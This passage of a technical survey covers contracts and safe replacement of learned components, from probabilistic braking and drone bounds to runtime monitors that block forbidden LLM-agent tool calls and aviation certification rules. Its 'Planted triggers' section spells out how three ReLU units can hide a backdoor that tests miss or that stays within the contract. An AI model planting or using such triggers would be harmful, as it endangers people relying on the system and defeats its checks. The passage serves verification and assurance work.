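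If two components meet their contracts with probability at least p₁ and p₂, both contracts hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, because the probability that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the two failure probabilities. If the evidence for the two bounds is independent, their confidence levels multiply.

In the main case study, a car must brake automatically before it gets too close to the car ahead. It has a radar that is accurate if that car is wide enough, a laser that is accurate without rain or snow, and a learned camera system with no guarantee of accuracy. The software uses the median of the three distances. If the radar and the laser are both accurate, the median is too, whatever the camera reports, because the median always falls within the range of their two readings. This argument covers 35% of the simulated situations. The tool can identify them from the starting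 conditions and count them as successes without running them, so all the testing time goes to the other 65%.

The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. It must keep a minimum distance from the wall and the ground, but must also approach them when it is far enough away. A drone that hovered far from the wall would therefore violate the contract. The proofs and sensor assumptions cover 53% of the situations.

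| Eight hours of simulation | Testing the whole system | With proofs and assumptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

For the braking system, the combined method gave a better bound after 15 minutes than ordinary testing did after eight hours, but a bound of 94.59% still allows a violation in about one run in 18. Of the remaining 5.41 percentage points, one comes from assuming that the brakes work as specified in at least 99% of cases. The drone's bound allows one violation in about 530 runs.

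These numbers depend on the simulator and the sensor guarantees. Vin and colleagues assumed those guarantees and left the difference between simulation and reality to future work. Both systems are also simplified, and in the braking study the sensor readings are just the true distance with random errors added.

Vin and colleagues argue that after a change to one component, engineers only need to recheck that component. This is true of the proofs, which cover all traces. But the rule for adding failure probabilities requires both bounds to refer to the same distribution of traces, and a new controller changes that distribution. If it makes the car follow more closely, the unchanged camera records different images, and its old test results no longer apply.

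### Contracts for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a database lookup or a payment service. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) compares agents to "probabilistic microservices", small software modules with underspecified constraints and some randomness. An early proposal, *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025), listed the documents each agent must receive and produce. More recent systems specify the tool calls, which a program can check without judging the agent's text.

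Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe one such system, ContrAgent. Each of its contracts has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the sequence of tool calls. A guarantee might allow refunds only after an approval, and only up to $42. If the agent tries to refund $50, ContrAgent blocks the call before the tool runs and sends the agent the rule it would have broken. Some guarantees require a later action, such as a confirmation after each refund. ContrAgent can't report a missing confirmation as a violation until the session ends, because the agent could still send it.

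Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service procedures from seven fields, including banking and healthcare, with 40 tasks in each. Some tasks asked for something the procedure permits, and others for something it forbids. The agent used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
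| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

When Xiao and colleagues applied the contracts to 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by many different models, the contracts caught about 75% of them, so the 98% isn't the share of all violations that the contracts catch. Giving the checker perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded raised the 75% by only 0.3 percentage points. Most of the missed cases therefore involved requirements that the contracts didn't cover.

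A contract on the sequence of calls can also reveal violations that a check of the final result misses. In another test, Xiao and colleagues looked at runs where the agent had left the customer database in the right state. With Claude 3.7, at least 97% of these runs still broke a written rule against sending text to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without this rule, the share of tasks that Claude 3.7 completed correctly in all four attempts rose from zero to between 19% and 59%, depending on the field. How much such violations matter depends on whether any other part of the system relies on the rule.

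He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, add a proof before the run. Each tool has a precondition and a postcondition, and separate rules cover the order of calls and the origin of the data in them. For example, before an airline agent cancels a booking, it must check that the customer has not already flown. The system works as follows:

1. The language model writes a plan as a small program with branches.
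2. A verifier checks that every tool call in the plan meets its precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the rules. If a check fails, the model repairs the plan, up to a fixed number of attempts.
3. During the run, a monitor checks each call that the agent proposes, since the agent may depart from the plan. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to find another way to finish the task.

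He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks and measured no violations with Soteria. With the other methods, at most 93% of runs in any test were free of violations. The success rates varied far more, from 9.3% to 90.4% depending on the model and the type of task. The results for the strongest of the four models, Claude Opus 4.6, were:

| Tasks | Completed without Soteria | Completed without Soteria and without violations | Completed with Soteria |
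|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The plans helped the agent finish airline and retail tasks more often and more correctly. For file and document tasks, enforcing the rules reduced the number it completed.

There were no violations because of the monitor. In an experiment on the airline tasks with a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, an unchecked plan led to 13 violations and a verified one to 10. Adding reusable sub-plans gave 12, and adding the monitor reduced the number to zero. The monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and He and colleagues used the same rules to count violations, so a correctly working monitor guaranteed a count of zero. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while reviewing the results. The experiment therefore shows that the monitor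 enforces the written rules, but it provides little evidence about whether those rules capture the whole policy.

### What remains of substitutability

Suppose callers rely on a postcondition always holding, and tests show that the replacement satisfies it in at least 99.9% of runs. The replacement may be a behavioural subtype, but the tests don't establish that. The callers' own proofs no longer apply, and their conclusions hold at best with some probability.

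A replacement can fully satisfy the old contract if that contract already allowed for failures. The contracts of Bhardwaj and colleagues have three parameters, p, δ and k. With probability at least p, the agent must break no hard rule during a session. With probability at least p, it must also correct any lapse in the soft rules larger than δ within k steps. An agent with a higher p and the same or lower δ and k also satisfies the old contract. But both values of p must refer to the same distribution of sessions, so the contract must state that distribution.

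Two specifications can still be compared by logic alone. Vin and colleagues prove that if one contract refines another, any probability bound for the stronger contract also holds for the weaker one. Their definition of refinement combines the precondition rule with the relaxed postcondition rule. An engineer can therefore test a network against its own, stronger contract and apply the result to the old module's contract without new tests, as long as the distribution of traces stays the same.

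A monitor still enforces its rules when the model changes. When Xiao and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and kept the same contracts, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks. With the procedure only in the prompt, the share blocked fell from 94% to 45%. But with ContrAgent, the agent completed 68% of permitted tasks, down from 90%, because a monitor cannot supply an ability that the model lacks.

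Engineers need to measure everything else again for each new model. Schuler, in *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, notes that a replacement can keep the same message format and still make different kinds of errors. He proposes recording, next to each interface, the assumptions about errors and operating conditions that other modules depend on. Engineers could look up which tests to repeat after a replacement, though a change in the distribution of inputs may still force them to test more widely.

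## What a passed check leaves open

The braking network g has been proved to conform to the old contract at every legal gap, whereas tests would have left some doubt. But the proof covers only what the contract mentions, so a car with g installed can still behave in ways its designers would reject.

### Permitted but unwanted behaviour

At a gap of 100 metres, the hand-written h leaves the brakes off and g brakes at half strength. The contract permits both because it allows any command from 0 to 1 beyond 20 metres.

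Other modules may depend on what h happened to do. For example, a simple brake-light module switches the lights on whenever the command is above 0. With h, the lights stay off at gaps of 50 metres or more, so drivers behind can tell when the car is slowing for an obstacle. With g, the lights are on at every legal gap except exactly 50 metres, which makes them useless as a warning.

A diagnostic module might check the distance sensor by inferring the gap from the command. If the hand-written module h returns 0.2, the gap must be 40 metres. The learned controller g returns 0.2 at both 40 and 70 metres, so at 70 metres the diagnostic module could report a fault in a healthy sensor.

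Both modules rely on behaviour of h that its contract never promised. This is an instance of Hyrum's law, which holds that if an interface has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the contract says. A braking module has few users, but engineers may spend years tuning the rest of the car around it.

Someone defending the subtype test would reply that the defect is in the specification. A hand-written replacement that braked at 100 metres would pass the same check and confuse the same modules. If the designers wanted the brakes off on an open road, they could have added a line to the contract:

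b = 0 whenever d ≥ 50

h meets this requirement, and g breaks it at every legal gap above 50 metres. The line has a price, because early braking is what lets a car with g stop from 19.4 metres per second instead of 15.8. Whether to pay that price is a decision for the designers, and the contract is the right place to record it.

That would be no comfort to the engineer approving g, though, if trained replacements produced such surprises more often than hand-written ones.

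### Trained and hand-written replacements

A programmer who writes a brake controller knows what brakes are for and would leave them off on an open road without being told, but a training algorithm is guided only by the reward. If the reward penalises collisions but not lost time, braking 100 metres from an obstacle carries no penalty. It even raises the reward, because the car can then stop from a higher speed. Training tends to produce whatever permitted behaviour raises the reward, including behaviour that the people who wrote the contract didn't realise they had allowed.

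Training data can also introduce behaviour that no programmer would think of. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. According to the report, data effectively specify a learned component, but always incompletely, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

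A network that learns to reproduce the old module h over the whole legal range will pick up most of the behaviour that the contract leaves out, including the open-road zero. A programmer who rewrites the module from the contract alone will preserve that behaviour only by luck. But copying doesn't guarantee a full match, since the ACAS Xu networks learned from a table and still differ from it in some states.

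Learning from a reward is probably more likely than careful programming to produce unwanted behaviour, but learning by imitation may be less likely to do so than rewriting the module from scratch. A fair experiment would use several programmers and several training runs to produce modules for the same contract, then count how many of the old module's behaviours remain in each.

Learning does make such behaviour harder to spot. A reviewer would question a line of code that increases braking as the obstacle gets further away, but would not see the same rule in thousands of weights. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report an international standards committee's concern that conventional methods are worse at predicting and detecting unexpected behaviour when a system learns from data.

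A verifier can help with the search if the old code still exists. The engineer asks it for legal gaps where g and h differ by more than 0.1, and it returns every gap above 60 metres. Requiring g to match h is too strict as a condition for accepting g, but comparing the two works well for listing unexpected differences. The engineers responsible for the other modules can then decide which differences matter and add those to the contract.

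### Inputs outside the precondition

The braking contract does not cover gaps above 100 metres, though old code often behaves sensibly there anyway. Suppose the distance sensor reports 655.35 metres, the largest number it can encode, when there is nothing ahead. h returns 0, the desired output. g returns about 6.05, so with the output clipped at 1, the car brakes fully on an empty road.

This is typical of ReLU networks. Beyond its last bend, such a network continues in a straight line, so its output grows without limit unless the slope is zero. The last bend of g is at 50 metres, and from there the command rises by 0.01 per metre.

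The caller is technically at fault for passing an illegal gap, but h may have masked that fault for years until the replacement exposed it. Before the swap, an engineer can log every call to the old module that violates the precondition. If there are any, the contract should cover them, for instance by requiring b = 0 at 655.35 metres, which the verifier can then check.

Another option is to keep unusual inputs away from the network. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* with a filter that blocks any input outside the scope of the training data. For the braking network, such a filter is a single comparison, and h could handle the inputs it rejects.

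For camera images, the filter is itself hard to build. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system meant only for freeways in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a freeway, but detecting fog takes computer vision, which makes mistakes. Detecting unfamiliar objects is no easier, because a network learns to represent only the features its training task requires and may miss an object that differs from familiar ones in some other way.

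According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA calls a model's output "intended behavior" when the input is inside its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, and "unintended behavior" otherwise. These terms can mislead, because g's braking at 100 metres counts as intended even if it is unwelcome, and only its response to readings like 655.35 counts as unintended.

### Properties that compare runs

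The contract applies to each run of the system separately. Some important requirements concern several runs together, and a replacement can break them even if each of its runs satisfies the contract.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, make this precise. They describe a run by its trace, the sequence of states it passes through. An ordinary property P is a set of traces, and a system with the set of possible traces T has the property if T ⊆ P. If a replacement's traces T′ are all among the old ones, then

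T′ ⊆ T ⊆ P

and the replacement has the property too. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces. A system has it if T as a whole is a member of H, and removing some traces from T can produce a set that is not.

Confidentiality is the standard example. Imagine a delivery van whose owner wants to hide whether it is loaded. The braking module knows the load, and a thief following the van can measure how hard it brakes. At a gap of 60 metres, the contract permits any command from 0 to 1, but two commands are enough to show the problem:

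| Van | Command | Permitted by the contract | Possible with the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Loaded | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Empty | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Empty | 0.2 | Yes | No |

If all four combinations can occur, a thief who observes 0.2 cannot conclude that the van is loaded, but with the replacement, the thief can. The replacement is still a refinement, because it does nothing that the contract forbids.

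Security researchers have long known that most standard forms of refinement preserve safety and liveness but do not, in general, preserve information-flow properties (Mantel 2001). *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* (McIver 2003) discusses the "refinement paradox", which arises when a specification leaves choices open. A component that knows a secret (a "mole") can then pass it on through an agreed code of permitted actions. The braking contract also leaves choices open, which allows many different networks to satisfy it but leaves room for such a code.

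A trained network could reveal a van's load through its braking without anyone intending it. A loaded van takes longer to stop, so training may well make the network brake harder when the van is loaded.

Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves one class of hyperproperties, the safety hyperproperties, whose violations show up in a finite number of finite runs. An example is the requirement that two runs with the same gaps have the same commands, whatever the load. If the old specification guarantees this, so does every refinement of it. The braking contract does not guarantee it, because it permits a command of 0.1 in one run and 0.2 in the other.

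An engineer who needs confidentiality therefore has to add it as a separate requirement. A verifier can check it with two linked copies of the network that receive the same gap but different loads. Withholding the load from the module is simpler. The original g receives only the gap, so the load cannot influence its command at a given gap.

Clarkson and Schneider also mention service level agreements, which may limit an average over many runs. If a contract permits each response to take between 2 and 8 milliseconds, a module that always takes 8 conforms, but a system that needs an average of at most 5 milliseconds will miss its target.

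### Timing, resources and progress

The braking contract specifies the command but not how long the module may take to compute it, so in a closed loop a correct command can arrive too late.

A controller whose every command satisfies the envelope's condition can still crash if the timing assumption behind the safety proof is false. The cruise-control envelope assumes at most 0.5 seconds between decisions, and it permits coasting at a gap of 51 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second. If a slow network stretches the interval to 0.8 seconds, the car has only 35 metres left at the next decision and needs 40 to stop. Even under full braking from then on, it hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second.

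The remedy is to measure the network's longest computation time on the real hardware and use that time in the proof. With an interval of 0.8 seconds, the envelope permits coasting only above 56 metres.

Networks have the advantage that their workload hardly varies between inputs. The PX4 drone network, for example, performs 15 × 64 + 64 × 32 + 32 × 4 = 3,136 multiplications for every input. A controller that solves an optimisation problem at each step may need many more calculations in a difficult situation than in an easy one.

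A predictable network can still use too much of a shared computer's time or memory and delay other modules. The contract should therefore state the time and memory limits and the hardware they apply to. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a change of hardware or software platform requires a new impact analysis, and earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

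Progress needs its own requirement too, since Liskov and Wing's definition covers only safety properties.

### Planted triggers

Someone with access to the training data or the weights could plant a trigger, an input that makes the network behave differently from usual. Three extra ReLU units are enough to hide one in the braking network:

spike(d) = 600·[ReLU(d − 12.344) − 2·ReLU(d − 12.345) + ReLU(d − 12.346)]

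This function is 0 everywhere except within a millimetre of 12.345 metres, where it rises to 0.6. If an attacker subtracts it from g, the command at 12.345 metres falls from about 0.75 to 0.15, below the required 0.5.

Tests would probably miss this, because the command is too low over a range only about 1.2 millimetres wide. Ten thousand tests at random legal gaps have about an 11% chance of hitting it. A sound verifier's bounds have to hold for every gap, so a proof that covers the whole legal region rules out every trigger that would break the contract there.

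The proof doesn't rule out triggers that stay within the contract. The attacker could move the spike to 60.5 metres, where g normally returns about 0.1, and add 0.8 instead of subtracting 0.6. The car would then brake at about 0.9 when the gap is almost exactly 60.5 metres, and the network would still conform. Holding a car at such a precise distance would be difficult, but a network that processes camera images can have triggers that are easier to produce, such as a sticker on a sign.

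A stronger contract can close much of this gap. The command from the original g never changes by more than 0.02 per metre, while the sides of the new spike change it by 800 per metre. An engineer could require, for all legal gaps d₁ and d₂:

|g(d₁) − g(d₂)| ≤ 0.02·|d₁ − d₂|

This rules out narrow spikes and makes tests far more informative. If the engineer tests the network at every whole metre, which takes 101 tests, each legal gap is at most half a metre from a tested one, so its command differs from a known command by at most 0.01.

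The method needs much more computation as the number of inputs grows. The same grid for five inputs has more than 10 billion points, and a grid for an image would be too large to check. A collision avoidance network also has to switch abruptly between advisories, so the limit could apply only to the costs it assigns to them.

A trigger can also lie outside the region that the proof covers, or exploit rounding, as in the sabotaged networks of Szász and colleagues. A runtime monitor catches either kind of trigger if it leads to illegal commands and the monitor also checks illegal inputs. If a trigger produces only legal commands, the remaining defence is to control who can alter the data and weights. The safety argument of Paul and colleagues requires that the training data contain no malicious samples. Verifying the network can't show this, so the evidence has to come from the development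 process.

### How aviation looks for unintended behaviour

Aviation standards have long required more than evidence that software conforms to its requirements. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers test each requirement, trace the code back to the requirements, and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that these tests execute. They measure coverage because code that no test reaches may do something the requirements don't call for.

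A coverage report would probably expose a trigger in ordinary code. If h contained the line "if the gap is 60.5, return 0.9", tests based on the contract would be unlikely to execute it. The report would show that the line had not been run, and somebody would have to explain it.

The spike's three units take part in every calculation the network makes, even when they contribute nothing. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. Tracing requirements to individual weights also fails, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

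EASA addresses this with "learning assurance", which extends the usual checks to the data and the training process. Developers must show that their data are complete and correctly labelled, and test the network on independent data. Christensen and colleagues add that EASA expects verification against a formal specification, numerical bounds on how well the network generalises, and evidence of stable behaviour throughout its operating domain. Tests on a finite sample can't establish all of this, which is one argument for Safety Nets.

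The FAA focuses more on the finished network. It wants developers to specify and measure characteristics including the expected error and the sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A thorough sensitivity analysis would expose the spike.

The FAA has agreed on a method for approving one replacement of this kind. Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally demanding algorithm with a compact network in its function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company submitted test results and descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process. The FAA did not relax its standards even though the network was only one part of a larger system.

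However, Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a low-stakes function. Aviation software has a design assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. This function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have fitted some learned systems, including one that classifies runway signs, into conventional assurance processes up to level C.

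### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA and NASA are also considering a more general approach, the "overarching properties", which began with an FAA workshop in 2015. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets out three properties that together should justify approving a product:

- **Intent:** the written requirements capture correctly and completely what the stakeholders want.
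- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements under all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

The subtype check is only part of correctness, which must hold under foreseeable operating conditions. These include all known abnormal conditions, so a known sensor reading of 655.35 metres would count even though the braking contract excludes it. Holloway warns against dismissing unlikely conditions, but also against demanding that engineers consider everything imaginable. In his view, history shows that people more often consider too few conditions than too many.

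If the designers want the brakes off on an open road and the contract doesn't say so, the contract doesn't capture their intent. No verifier can detect this, because that would require comparing the contract with what people have in mind. In this approach, the stakeholders include safety assessors and regulators, so their wishes count as well as those of the old module's users.

Innocuity deals with surplus behaviour. Holloway explains that the properties allow it because engineers often reuse a component when they need only some of its functions. They may keep the other functions if they can show that these do no harm.

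It is hard even to say which part of a network is surplus, because the same unit can both meet a requirement and produce behaviour that nobody required. For example, the half-strength braking at 100 metres comes from the second unit of g, ReLU(d − 50), but deleting that unit would change the command at 100 metres to −1, which breaks the contract.

A control envelope can avoid this difficulty for collisions. If its safety proof covers every permitted command, no surplus behaviour within the envelope can cause a collision as long as the proof's assumptions hold, so the engineer doesn't need to know which units produce that behaviour. Other harms, such as a leak of confidential information, need separate arguments.

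Holloway calls it an assumption that the three properties are sufficient, and his document is not official guidance. The approach may also be useful outside aviation. *From Skepticism to Understanding* lists the belief that it applies only to aviation as one of five misconceptions.

### A runway example

Paul and colleagues tried the approach on a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings supply images, from which neural networks estimate the aircraft's position and angle relative to the centre line. The flight management system and autopilot then steer. Paul and colleagues assigned the system to level A for the study.

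They found innocuity the hardest property to show, because engineers can't always identify parts of a network and trace them to requirements. So in their argument, engineers list every way the network component could contribute to an unacceptable effect, then show that a requirement on the component or on the software after it deals with each one. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if the three lateral corrections disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

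The argument depends on the list of failures being complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove for a system operating in the real world. The safeguard in the example can also miss a failure. If all three networks make the same mistake, their corrections agree and the system reports nothing.

The requirement for the network is less exact than the braking contract. The network must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway when it receives a filtered image, but the requirement gives no tolerance. No such network is perfectly accurate, so someone would have to add a tolerance before deciding whether the network conforms.

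### The rules in late 2026

Aviation authorities are still writing the rules for learned components. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and describes it as a response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal will adapt these standards to individual areas of aviation.

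In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its concept paper. The draft adds technical guidance on reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent.

The main industry standard will be ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target date while the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft.

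| Document | Coverage | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's first proposal | General standards for AI that assists or works with people | Comments closed in March 2026, replies pending in September |
| EASA's concept paper, third issue | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Supervised learning with fixed weights, up to level C | Draft due by 31 December 2026 |
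| EUROCAE report on information security | Security concerns for AI-based systems | Draft due by 31 December 2026 |
| EUROCAE report on reinforcement learning | Gaps in ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft due by 30 June 2027 |

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has reservations about ED-324 because it emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the finished network. Behavioural subtyping is consistent with the FAA's position, since it judges a module by what it does. But the development process matters too, because a trigger can change a network's behaviour without violating the contract.

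The first issue of ED-324 leaves out information security, so it will offer little help against planted triggers. It also excludes networks trained by reinforcement learning. The ACAS Xu networks learned from a table, which fits the standard's restriction to supervised learning. But Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, and a system whose failure is classified as catastrophic would need a higher assurance level than the standard covers.
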